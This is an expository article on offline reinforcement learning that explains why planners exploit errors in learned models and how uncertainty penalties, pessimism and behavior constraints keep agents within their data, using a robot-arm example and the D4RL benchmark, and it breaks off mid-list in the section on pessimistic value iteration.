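# Keeping AI Agents Within Their Training Data: Uncertainty Penalties, Pessimism and Behavior Constraints

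## Learning from fixed data, and why planners exploit model errors

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act so as to maximize a numerical reward. The agent usually learns by trial and error, adjusting its behavior after it sees the result of each action. In offline reinforcement learning, it must learn only from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their outcomes, recorded while a person or another controller was in charge. Offline agents tend to fail when they search for the plan with the highest predicted reward, because that plan is often unlike anything in the data and its predicted reward is wrong. Several families of methods try to prevent this by keeping the agent close to the data, where its predictions are reliable.

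### The vocabulary, on a robot arm

Suppose a robot arm moves cups from a bin into a box. Its *state*, s, is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, including the joint angles, the positions of the cups, and whether the gripper is holding one. An *action*, a, is a command to the motors. After each action, the arm receives a *reward*, r, which might be 1 when a cup lands in the box, −10 when one breaks, and 0 otherwise. A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives the arm's action, or the probability of each action, in each state.

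The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a cup that reaches the box a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 times as much as one that reaches it immediately. The aim of learning is to find a policy π that maximizes the expected return J(π).

Two kinds of learned prediction can guide the arm towards such a policy. A *world model*, or dynamics model, predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. For example, it might predict where the cup will end up if the gripper closes at a given place and speed. A planner can chain these predictions into a *rollout*, a sequence of simulated steps, and compare plans without moving the arm. A *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy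 afterwards. An arm with accurate Q-values for the best policy needs no planner or simulation, since it can take whichever action has the highest Q-value.

Now suppose the arm may not practice and must learn from last year's logs. The logs contain a few million records of state, action, reward and next state. Some came from a cautious hand-written controller and others from people steering the arm remotely. The policy or mixture of policies that produced a dataset is called its *behavior policy*.

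People accept learning only from fixed data when trials cost too much or could hurt someone. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give medicine as an example in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Treatment histories record what physicians did and what followed, while letting a half-trained policy treat patients would be unacceptable. Simulation often can't replace these trials. Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that an accurate simulator is hard to build when patients, users or students are part of the environment. Robots can usually practice, but fixed data is still attractive because data from old tasks can help with new ones.

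The learned policy is meant to outperform the behavior policy. To box more cups than the old controller did, the arm must sometimes act differently, and the logs do not record what would have happened then. Standard machine learning assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Levine and colleagues stress that an agent that improves on its data breaks this assumption by design.

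### How picking the best turns error into optimism

Wrong predictions would matter less if they erred in both directions and cancelled out. Optimization prevents the cancelling.

Suppose the arm must choose among 100 grips, all truly worth 0. Its estimate of each grip's value is unbiased, with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. Any one estimate has only a 0.6 percent chance of exceeding 2.5, but there is a 46 percent chance that at least one of the 100 does. If F(v) is the probability that one estimate falls below v, then the largest of n estimates falls below v with probability F(v)ⁿ, because all n must. For n = 100, the mean of that distribution is about 2.5. If the arm picks the grip with the highest estimate, it therefore overestimates that grip's value by about 2.5 on average.

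*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in business decision analysis, where the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. It keeps growing as options are added, but more and more slowly, reaching about 3.2 with a thousand. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that also covers options of unequal value. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as that of the truly best option, which averages zero when the estimates are unbiased.

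The disappointment is greatest when all the grips have the same true value. If one grip is far better than the rest, the arm will usually choose it, and the disappointment shrinks. Errors shared by all plans also do less harm. A model that underestimates friction by the same amount everywhere inflates the predicted value of every plan equally, so their ranking doesn't change.

The problem is worse in offline learning because the errors vary widely in size. Suppose the logs contain plenty of evidence on 90 of the grips, whose estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.1, and almost none on the other ten, whose estimates still have a standard deviation of 1. All 100 are still worth 0, but the grip with the highest estimate is now one of the ten poorly documented ones more than 99% of the time. This happens because the largest errors occur where the data are scarcest, and choosing the highest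 estimate favors large overestimates, even though nothing in the arm's objective favors unfamiliar grips.

### Errors in the world model

Such errors can enter when the model predicts the next state. Suppose the gripper in the logs always closed at between 1 and 5 centimeters a second. A neural network trained on those logs will still return a prediction for 40 centimeters a second. If it wrongly predicts that the gripper will grasp the cup at that speed, a planner that searches over speeds will find and choose it, and the real gripper will knock the cup away. This is *model exploitation*, the choice of plans that score well only because the model is wrong about them. Rollouts make the problem worse because each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction, so one bad step can take all the later ones outside the training data.

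Levine and colleagues reproduce a bound, from earlier work by Janner and colleagues, on how far the real return can fall below the return under the model:

J(π) ≥ J_model(π) − [ 2γ·r_max·(ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ)² + 4·r_max·ε_π / (1 − γ) ]

Here r_max is the largest possible reward, ε_m bounds the average error of a one-step prediction, and ε_π bounds the distance between the learned policy and the behavior policy. Both bounds use total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

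This bound guarantees little unless the model is very accurate. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can have a return above 100. If the policy matches the behavior policy exactly (ε_π = 0) and the model's one-step error is 1 percent, the subtracted term is 198, so the bound guarantees nothing. The model's error has to drop to about 0.05 percent before the term comes down to 10. These are worst-case figures, and real losses can be far smaller. The bound still shows that small errors add up over long horizons, because one term has (1 − γ)² in its denominator. In that term, departure from the behavior policy counts twice as much as model error.

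If a world model is used to prove that a plan is safe, the proof holds for the real arm only where the model is accurate, and searching for a high-scoring plan can take the arm outside that region.

### Errors in the value estimate

An agent can do without a world model and learn Q-values straight from the logs, but the same problem returns by another route. The standard method, Q-learning, goes through the records and moves each Q(s, a) towards a target:

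target = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The reward r and the next state s′ come from the log, but the last term is the learner's current estimate of the best it could do from s′. The maximum is taken over every command the motors accept, including grips that appear nowhere in the data. If the network overestimates the value of one of those grips enough to make it the maximum, that estimate becomes part of the target for an action that is in the data. The next pass carries the error back to the preceding states.

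Taking the maximum is enough on its own to inflate value estimates, even for agents that can practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that estimation errors from any source can push the target upward, even when the estimates are correct on average. They then found that DQN, a Q-learning system that plays Atari video games, ended up with value estimates consistently above the returns it actually achieved. In two games with extreme overestimation, scores fell as it set in. Their remedy, Double DQN, uses one network to choose the action and another to score it. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), this removes only part of the bias. It also cannot make up for missing data, so if the logs never show a certain grip, the second network's score for that grip is a guess too.

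An agent that could practice would try the overrated grip, drop the cup, and lower its estimate, but an offline agent never gets that correction. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting problem *extrapolation error*, in which state-action pairs missing from the data are given unrealistic values. They trace it to three related causes. First, there may be no data near the action in question. Second, in an environment with randomness, a finite log gives inaccurate estimates of the odds of each next state. Third, training gives the most weight to pairs that are common in the log, which may be rare under the new policy.

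Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains a policy alongside its Q-values. One dataset held a million steps from an agent that added heavy random noise to its actions for variety, and another held a million steps from an expert. For a third test, they trained two agents side by side with the same algorithm on the same growing dataset, but let only one choose the actions. In all three tests, the agent that only learned from the data did much worse than the agent that gathered it, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The side-by-side test is the strongest evidence because neither the algorithm nor the quality of the data can explain the gap.

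In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. An agent trained on expert data had negative real returns but hugely positive Q-values, and more data did not close the gap. Their analysis shows that the total error at a state and action is at most the fresh error from the current round of training plus γ times the worst error at the next state from the round before. If the fresh error can reach δ everywhere, the total can reach δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ at γ = 0.99. Training directly reduces the fresh error only for state-action pairs in the data, but the worst error can come from any pair.

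Learning from fixed data does not always fail. Levine and colleagues cite QT-Opt, a Q-learning system that learned to grasp objects from camera images using about 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice on the robot still improved it considerably. Data from a behavior policy that acts uniformly at random are also fairly safe to learn from, because any action can appear in them. The risk is greatest when the data cover a narrow range of behavior, as they do when they come from a competent, consistent controller.

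### Three kinds of remedy, and a common yardstick

Researchers have responded in three main ways. Some subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward. The penalty grows with the model's estimated error, which they often judge by how much several models trained on the same data disagree. Others lower the value estimate where there is little data, an approach called *pessimism* or *conservatism*. Others use *behavior regularization*, a penalty or constraint that keeps the learned policy close to the behavior policy. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) note in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that most offline algorithms use some form of caution like this, though their own method does not.

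Much of the evidence on these methods comes from one benchmark, *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), which pairs fixed datasets, typically of about a million steps, with simulators. Researchers train an algorithm on the dataset alone, then run the resulting policy in the simulator to measure how well it performs. Real systems would be a better test, but few researchers have access to them, and methods for judging a policy from logged data alone were not reliable enough.

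The most familiar tasks are three simulated walkers and runners: Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The names of their datasets recur throughout the literature. "Random" data come from an untrained policy and "medium" data from a partly trained one. "Medium-replay" contains everything the agent experienced while training to the medium level, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data in equal parts. Other tasks include a robot hand with 25 human demonstrations per task, a robot arm in a kitchen, driving, and mazes in which the agent must join pieces of different logged routes.

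Scores follow one formula:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a random return of −280.18 and an expert return of 12,135. A policy that earns 6,000 therefore scores 100 × 6,280.18 / 12,415.18, or about 51. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 100.

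A score of 100 means different things on different tasks. For the walkers and runners, it is the level of an agent that learned by ordinary trial and error. For the robot hand, it is the level of a policy that first copied people and then practiced. For the kitchen, it is an estimate of the highest possible score. Averages across tasks therefore combine scores measured against different standards. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks leave randomness in the environment largely unexplored, though it is prominent in medicine and finance.

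## What it means to stay within the data

Keeping an agent "within its data" can mean several things. Take one pair of a state s and an action a, such as a certain position of the arm and cups and a certain grip:

- The pair is *in the dataset* if the logs contain a record of exactly that action in exactly that state.
- It is *in the support* of the data distribution if the process that produced the logs gives it positive probability. *LASER* (2026) writes this as supp(p) = {x | p(x) > 0}. A pair can be in the support and still be missing from the logs by chance.
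- It is *well sampled* if the logs contain many records at or near it.
- It is *accurately modeled* if the agent's prediction there is close to the truth.

A planner needs an accurate model, but an offline agent cannot test for accuracy, so methods use one of the other three properties as a substitute. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair in-distribution if its probability density exceeds a chosen level c, and acknowledges that this does not guarantee an accurate model.

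### Why literal support is of little use

Joint angles and motor commands are continuous, so the arm will almost never return to a recorded state exactly. A rule that allowed only recorded pairs of states and commands would therefore almost always leave the arm with no permitted command.

A rule based on literal support has the opposite fault. Suppose the old controller aimed to close the gripper at 3 centimeters a second and added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so every speed is in the support and the rule would exclude nothing, not even a speed of 40, where the density is less than 10⁻²⁹⁷ of the peak.

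Even when the support has edges, finding them takes a lot of data. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that balls of radius ε around enough sampled actions approximate the support at a given state to within ε. The number of samples their theorem requires grows at least as fast as (2/ε)^d, where d is the number of action dimensions. For an arm with seven motors, halving ε multiplies the requirement by at least 2⁷ = 128. These samples must all come from the same state, but logs with continuous states usually hold only one action per state.

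Every practical method therefore uses a proxy. Mao and colleagues distinguish four proxies, the last of which they propose themselves. In each, the designer chooses the limit ε.

| Constraint | What it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Any policy whose distance from the behavior policy is at most ε | Ties the agent to the habits of a poor behavior policy |
| Support | Actions whose density under the behavior policy exceeds ε | Needs an accurate model of the behavior policy |
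| Sample | Only actions recorded in that state | Rules out better actions close to the recorded ones |
| Neighborhood | Actions within a distance ε of one recorded in that state | Value errors can grow as ε grows |

A policy can satisfy a support constraint while violating a density constraint, or the reverse. Suppose the behavior policy uses an excellent grip 1 percent of the time. A policy that always uses this grip stays inside the support, yet its total variation distance from the behavior policy is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. Another policy might copy the behavior policy 99 percent of the time and otherwise use a grip the behavior policy never uses. Its distance is only 0.01, but it leaves the support in 1 percent of its actions. *LASER* points out more generally that, depending on the distance used, such constraints may fail to prevent unfamiliar actions or may limit improvement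 over the behavior policy.

Some methods therefore use each action's density directly. In *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) train a generative neural network to estimate the behavior policy's density and penalize actions whose estimated density is low. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a fixed penalty below a density threshold and none above it. A low threshold lets the agent use more of the data but increases the risk of extrapolation, as *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) explains.

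A familiar action can also lead to a state where no familiar action remains. Kang and colleagues therefore score each action by the lowest data density the agent must pass through afterwards, assuming it makes the best later choices. They illustrate this with a simple system that spirals outward unless a controller holds it in. When the data came from small random commands, the system could stay in the densely sampled region only if it started in a small area near the center, whereas data from a stabilizing controller let it stay from most starting points in the region.

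### Coverage: comparing where a policy goes with where the data are

Whether a whole policy stays within the data depends on where it spends its time. Its *occupancy measure* gives the discounted share of time it spends on each pair:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a under π)

*Coverage* describes how densely the data sample those same pairs. Jiang and Xie measure it by the largest ratio between the policy's occupancy and the data distribution d^D:

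C_π = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a)

A low ratio means good coverage. The lowest possible value is 1, when the two distributions are identical. The ratio is infinite if the policy visits a pair that has zero probability under the data distribution. In that case, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions, according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025).

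Suppose a new policy spends 20 percent of its time on cups in the back corner of the bin, where only 0.1 percent of the data lie. The ratio there is 0.2 / 0.001 = 200 if the policy and the data are spread the same way within the corner, and higher at some pairs if they aren't. Elsewhere the ratio can be as low as 0.8 / 0.999, or about 0.8, but only the maximum counts.

With a ratio of 200, a test on held-out logs can miss a serious error. Suppose the world model is perfect outside the corner and has a squared error of 1 inside it. The average squared error over the data is 0.001, so the model would look excellent in the test. Over the states and actions that the new policy visits, the average is 0.2. In general, the average squared error under the policy can be up to C_π times the average under the data.

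More data can compensate for a high ratio. A million records would include about a thousand from the corner, which may be plenty. Jiang and Xie's bound on the error of a policy's estimated return grows with √(C_π / n), where n is the number of records, so a ratio of 200 requires 200 times as many records as a ratio of 1 to achieve the same bound. But an engineer usually cannot compute C_π from the logs, because it depends on where the new policy would go in the real environment. C_π is mainly used to state the assumptions of a proof.

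Proofs differ in which policies they require the data to cover. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) ranks the usual assumptions from strong to weak. The strongest requires the data distribution to give positive probability to every state-action pair that any policy could reach. A somewhat weaker one requires a finite ratio for all policies. The weakest requires the data to cover the pairs visited by one optimal policy.

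Covering every policy can be impractical. Jiang and Xie give the example of a branching tree in which every sequence of actions leads to its own state. Two choices at each of 20 steps produce about a million paths (2²⁰), so however the data are spread, some path has a ratio of at least a million. Covering one good policy is far easier, because logs from a competent controller may already do it. An agent that chooses the policy with the highest estimated value needs the broader coverage, because overestimating any policy can lead it to choose that policy. Pessimistic methods can work with coverage of just one good policy, which is the main theoretical argument for them.

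### Penalizing uncertainty or penalizing distance

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, divide cautious methods according to what their penalties measure. *Uncertainty-aware* methods subtract a bound on how wrong the estimate could be, given the data. *Proximal* methods subtract a distance between the new policy and the action frequencies in the logs:

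uncertainty-aware: V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)] − α·u(s)

proximal: V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)] − α·TV(s) / (1 − γ)²

V(s) is the estimated value of following the policy from state s. The expectation E uses the rewards and transitions in the data, u(s) is the uncertainty bound, TV(s) is the total variation distance at s, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of caution.

If the excellent but rare grip is used in 1 percent of visits to a state, a million logged visits give 10,000 records of it. If its outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of their average is 0.01. With only a hundred logged visits, there is one record and the standard error is 1. An uncertainty penalty can reflect this hundredfold difference, but a distance penalty is the same in both cases because the grip's share of the data is the same.

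Buckman and colleagues prove that a proximal penalty is an uncertainty penalty with a very crude estimate of uncertainty. They split the new policy's uncertainty into the logged policy's uncertainty and the extra uncertainty from acting differently. They replace the uncertainty of each action with 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible error when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The extra uncertainty then depends only on the distance between the two policies. A proximal method therefore treats every departure from the logged behavior as if the data contained no information about it. Any better bound on the uncertainty gives a tighter penalty.

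As the data grow without limit, an uncertainty-aware method approaches the best policy. A proximal method may never reach it, because its penalty does not shrink as data are added. If α is at least 1 − γ, which is only 0.01 when γ = 0.99, the proximal method in the formula above imitates the logged behavior.

The researchers tested these predictions on an 8-by-8 grid, varying the quality of the logged policy and the amount of data. The results broadly matched the theory, which predicted that the uncertainty-aware method would do best and that the proximal method would improve somewhat on imitation. They then ran neural networks on four small Atari-style games, but only with the proximal penalty, because they considered finding a usable uncertainty bound for neural networks an unsolved problem. The proximal agent usually imitated good data well and improved on more varied data. In the game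 Freeway, however, it barely beat imitation, while an agent with no penalty was nearly optimal on some datasets.

Their conclusion that uncertainty-aware methods are "strictly better" therefore holds only if the bound actually limits the error. On a small grid, counting visits can provide such a bound. But a neural network's estimate of its own uncertainty may be too low where its prediction is wrong, and a crude distance penalty could then be safer. Which penalty works better in practice depends on how closely the uncertainty estimates match the real error.

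### Four test cases

In one recording, the arm lifts a cup cleanly and then drops it beside the box. In another, it fumbles the lift but places the cup neatly. A new policy could lift as in the first recording and place as in the second. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as *stitching*, which combines segments of different trajectories into one that the dataset does not contain.

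Although the full route is new, each step is familiar, and a world model or Q-function predicts one step at a time. Jiang and Xie illustrate the difference this makes with a single state and two actions, which the behavior policy chooses between at random. A policy that always takes the same action has a coverage ratio of 2. For a method that compares whole trajectories, the ratio doubles with each step and passes a million after 20. Q-learning can stitch because the value of the good ending spreads back to earlier steps. Methods that imitate whole recorded sequences are weaker at stitching, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

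Stitching works only if the two recordings pass through nearly the same state and the recorded state includes everything relevant. If the cup was wet in one recording and dry in the other, and the logs do not record wetness, the combined plan may fail even though each half worked in its own recording.

Suppose someone accidentally bumps the table, a cup lands upside down, and the robot arm happens to pick it up. That state and grip are now in the dataset's support because they occurred once. But if success depends partly on luck, a single record is weak evidence of how well the grip works.

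Buckman and colleagues give an extreme example with 1,000 actions. One succeeds 99 percent of the time and has 10,000 records. The other 999 succeed 1 percent of the time and have one record each. About ten of these bad actions will have succeeded on their only try, which gives them a perfect average. An agent that picks the highest average will therefore almost always choose a bad action, even though every action appears in the data.

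A distance penalty can miss the problem with the upside-down cup. The only recorded grip makes up 100 percent of the logged behavior in that state, so the penalty for repeating it is zero. An uncertainty penalty based on counts would be large. But if the same grip always had the same result, one record could be enough, so the number of records an agent needs depends on how random the environment is.

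A model can be accurate outside the region its data covers if the physics is simple. Suppose a motor's speed is proportional to its current, and the logged currents are spread evenly between −1 and 1 ampere. A current of 2 amperes is outside the support, so a policy that uses it has an infinite coverage ratio. Yet a proportional model has only one number to fit, the ratio of speed to current. If that number is off by w, the average squared error over the data is w²/3. At 2 amperes the squared error is 4w², which is 12 times as large but still tiny if w is tiny.

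Jiang and Xie describe a coverage measure that applies this logic to value estimates that are linear in known features. It measures whether the data cover the relevant directions among the features, and it can be finite when C_π is infinite. Its reliability depends on whether the assumed structure is correct. If the motor reaches its top speed at 1.5 amperes, the prediction at 2 amperes is wrong, and no one could detect the error from the logs.

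If the old controller often smashed cups against the box, the data contains many such crashes, and they are easy to predict. Neither type of penalty would discourage them, and an agent that closely imitated the controller would repeat them. The agent avoids them only if they lower the reward or break a separate safety rule.

Some safety methods avoid this problem by selecting their training data. In *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023) train a filter that overrides actions likely to take a robot away from the states in its demonstrations. They assume that every demonstration is safe and that none includes a state from which failure is unavoidable.

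Deleting crashes from a mixed dataset can create a different danger, because the model may then fail to predict crashes. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered one of the hazards. When they had the model predict what would happen if the car drove into that hazard, the prediction showed the car jumping to a safe place.

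Their own filter blocks both failures that the model can predict and actions it is too uncertain about. They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The arm failed in 41 percent of runs with no filter, 30 percent with a filter for known failures alone, and 28 percent with a filter trained only on successful runs, which treated anything unfamiliar as dangerous. With the combined filter, it failed in 20 percent. Most of that last drop came from an increase in runs that ended in neither success nor failure, from 1 to 8 percent, while the success rate rose only from 71 to 72 percent.

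"In support", "predictable" and "safe" are three different properties. Support depends on how people collected the data, while predictability also depends on the randomness of the environment and the assumptions built into the model. Safety depends on which outcomes people want to avoid, which the density of the data doesn't show.

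## The argument for pessimism, premise by premise

An uncertainty penalty does not promise safety. What it promises is that the agent will earn nearly as much reward as some good policy that the data cover well. The argument runs as follows:

1. The penalty is at least as large as the model's error wherever the planner may go.
2. A policy's predicted return minus its penalties is therefore a lower bound on its true return.
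3. The planner finds the policy with the highest lower bound.
4. The data cover some good policy well, so that policy's penalties are small.

The planner's policy is therefore nearly as good as the well-covered policy. Its true return is at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the well-covered policy's lower bound. That second bound is only slightly below the well-covered policy's true return.

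The argument holds even if the model is badly wrong about most of what a robot arm could do, provided the penalty is large in those cases. But premise 1 is hard to satisfy, because the planner searches for the plan with the highest score. If the penalty is too small for one grip in a thousand and the model overrates that grip, the search will tend to find it. This is the optimizer's curse again, this time through errors in the penalty.

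### A single choice between two grips

The argument is easiest to check on a *bandit*, a problem with one state in which the agent picks an option and immediately receives its reward. Suppose the robot arm can pick up a cup with grip A or grip B, and the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In the logs, grip A succeeded in 240 of 400 tries and grip B in 3 of 4.

*Hoeffding's inequality* limits how misleading these averages can be. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average of n independent tries exceeds the true mean by more than b with probability at most exp(−2nb²). To keep the total chance of such an error below δ across k options, allow each option a chance of δ/k and solve for b:

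b = √( ln(k/δ) / (2n) )

With k = 2 and δ = 0.05, the figures are:

| Grip | Record | Average | Margin b | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 of 400 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| B | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.07 |

An agent that goes by the average picks B, and one that goes by the lower bound picks A.

If B's true average reward is 0.9 per cup and A's is about 0.6, the cautious choice loses about 0.3 per cup. The arm never tries B again, so it collects no data that could reveal the loss. Four tries were too few to establish how good B is. A grip that works 90 percent of the time has a 0.29 probability of succeeding exactly three times in four, and a grip that works half the time has a 0.25 probability. Thirty successes in forty tries would have been enough for the arm to choose B, because the average is the same but B's lower bound rises to 0.535, just above A's 0.532.

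The guarantee allows for this loss. Jiang and Xie give a short proof that the lower-bound rule loses at most the gap between the best option's true value and its lower bound. If the averages are also at most b below the true values, that gap is at most 2b. If A is the better grip, the loss is therefore at most 0.14. If B is better, the limit is 1.36, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 1. So the pessimistic agent needs good data only on the best option, while an agent that picks the highest average needs good data on every option.

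*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) proves that this difference can persist with any amount of data. For any dataset of at least 500 records, there is a bandit in which more than 90 percent of the data come from the best option, but the highest-average rule still loses nearly 0.3 in expectation. The lower-bound rule's loss shrinks roughly as 1/√n in such cases.

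The same work shows that an agent with no penalty picks the option with the highest average, while one with a very heavily weighted penalty picks the option with the most records, which is imitation. Imitation works very well when the best option makes up more than half of the data, because the chance of missing it falls exponentially as records accumulate, but it can fail completely when that share is less than half. No single setting of the lower-bound rule is optimal in both situations, at least when there is only one state.

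### From one choice to a long plan

For a plan with many steps, we need to convert errors in predicting the next state into an error in the total return. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows how to do this for a method that trains a policy inside a learned world model and penalizes uncertain steps.

Let T(s, a) be the real distribution of next states after action a in state s, and let T̂(s, a) be the model's prediction of it. Let V^π(s) be the true expected return from state s under policy π. Assume for simplicity that the agent knows the reward function, so the model can be wrong only about next states. The error that matters at a single step is

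G(s, a) = E[V^π(s′) for s′ from T̂(s, a)] − E[V^π(s′) for s′ from T(s, a)]

G is the average true value of the model's predicted next state minus that of the real next state. If the model predicts that the gripper always holds the cup, but the cup really slips half the time, G is half the difference in value between holding the cup and having dropped it.

The *telescoping lemma* adds up these errors:

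J_model(π) − J(π) = γ · Σₜ γᵗ · E_model[G(sₜ, aₜ)]

J(π) is the policy's true expected return and J_model(π) is its expected return in the model. E_model averages over the states and actions the policy visits in the model's simulations.

We can see why this holds by considering a run that follows the model for the first j steps and the real world after that. Its expected return is J(π) at j = 0 and approaches J_model(π) as j grows. Increasing j to j + 1 changes only the transition out of state s_j, which changes the expected return by γ^(j+1) · E_model[G(s_j, a_j)]. Summed over all j, these changes equal J_model(π) − J(π), because the intermediate returns cancel.

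The lemma suits an offline agent because it averages over simulated states, which the agent can generate. However, G contains V^π, which the agent doesn't know. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, then V^π lies between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ), so the size of G is at most r_max/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between T̂(s, a) and T(s, a).

Yu and colleagues call a function u(s, a) an *admissible error estimator* if it is at least as large as this distance for every state and action. That is the exact form of premise 1. They then set the penalty's weight λ and train the policy on a reduced reward r̃:

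λ = γ · r_max / (1 − γ)

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

The expected total discounted uncertainty of π in the model is U(π) = Σₜ γᵗ · E_model[u(sₜ, aₜ)]. With the reduced reward, the return of π in the model is J_model(π) − λU(π). By the lemma, this return is at most J(π), which proves premise 2.

Now let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalized return, as in premise 3, and let π be any other policy:

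J(π̂) ≥ J_model(π̂) − λU(π̂), because the penalized return is a lower bound

J_model(π̂) − λU(π̂) ≥ J_model(π) − λU(π), because π̂ has the highest penalized return

J_model(π) − λU(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π), because the model underrates π by at most λU(π)

Since π could be any policy, the theorem follows:

J(π̂) ≥ max over π of [ J(π) − 2λ · U(π) ]

The factor of 2 appears because the model may underrate a good policy by λU(π), and the planner then subtracts another λU(π) as the uncertainty penalty.

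Suppose λ is 99, one policy has a true return of 60 and a total uncertainty of 0.05, and another has a true return of 90 and a total uncertainty of 0.4. The theorem guarantees the planner a true return of at least 60 − 9.9 = 50.1 because the safer policy is available, whereas the better one alone would guarantee only 90 − 79.2 = 10.8. The planner gets the higher guarantee without knowing either true return. If its search falls short of the best penalized return, the guarantee drops by the same amount.

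Premise 4 bears on the term U(π). The behavior policy is a natural choice for the well-covered policy, because the model learned from that policy's data and should be fairly accurate in the states it visits. The theorem then implies that the new policy is at worst slightly inferior to the behavior policy. Any other policy with low uncertainty can play the same role, including one that combines parts of different recordings.

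### How loose the constant is

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, λ = 0.99 × 1/0.01 = 99. A model error of 0.02 at one step adds a penalty of 1.98, more than the largest possible reward for that step. If the error is 0.02 at every step, the penalties add up to 198, nearly twice the largest possible return, so the lower bound is negative for every policy.

The penalized reward can still rank policies sensibly. In a task that never ends, a penalty that is equal at every step subtracts the same total from every policy, so their order doesn't change. The penalty affects the choice only when the error estimate varies. Raising the estimate from 0.02 to 0.03 increases the penalty by 0.99, about as much as the largest reward. However, the ranking can go wrong in tasks that end at the first failure. If every step has a negative penalized reward, a policy that fails quickly collects fewer penalties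 and can score higher than one that lasts longer.

Part of the looseness comes from the way the bound adds up errors. The standard result on how much a policy's value can change when the model is wrong is the *simulation lemma*, and it also gives 198 in this example. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof adds a fresh 2 percent of misplaced probability at every step. After a hundred steps that makes 200 percent, which is impossible. They track the share of probability on which the model and the real world still agree. This share is at least 0.98ᵗ after t steps, or about 13 percent after a hundred. If the reward function is known and ε is the total variation error per step, their bound for rewards between 0 and 1 is

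|J_model(π) − J(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

For ε = 0.02 this is about 66. Lobel and Parr prove with a two-state example that no smaller bound is possible. Suppose a machine earns 1 at every step until it breaks permanently, with a 2 percent chance of breaking at each step. A model in which the machine never breaks predicts a return of 100, but the true return is about 34. The MOPO penalty is therefore about three times larger than it needs to be here, though a 2 percent error can still make the true return two-thirds lower than predicted.

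Total variation distance also makes the bound looser. Suppose the cup is certain to land in one position and the model predicts a position a millimeter away. The two distributions don't overlap, so their distance is 1, the maximum, just as if the model had put the cup in another room. Yu and colleagues offer an alternative for cases where nearby states have similar values. If moving the state by a distance x changes V^π by at most L·x, then G is at most L times the *Wasserstein distance*. When the environment and model are deterministic, this is the distance between the predicted and actual next states, so the penalty for a one-millimeter error could be tiny. But an agent usually can't verify the assumption about V^π, and the assumption is doubtful in a task where one more millimeter tips a cup off the table.

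### Pessimistic value iteration

The same argument works without a separate world model. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, consider tasks with a fixed number of steps H, rewards between 0 and 1, and no discounting. Their algorithm, *pessimistic value iteration*, starts at the last step and works backward. At each step h, it does the following:

1. It uses the data to estimate, for every state and action, the expected reward plus the value of the next state.
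2. It subtracts a penalty Γ_h(s, a) from that estimate.
3. It limits the result to between 0 and H − h + 1, the most reward that can remain.
4. It chooses the action with the highest result in each state, and uses that result as the state's value when it moves back to step h − 1.

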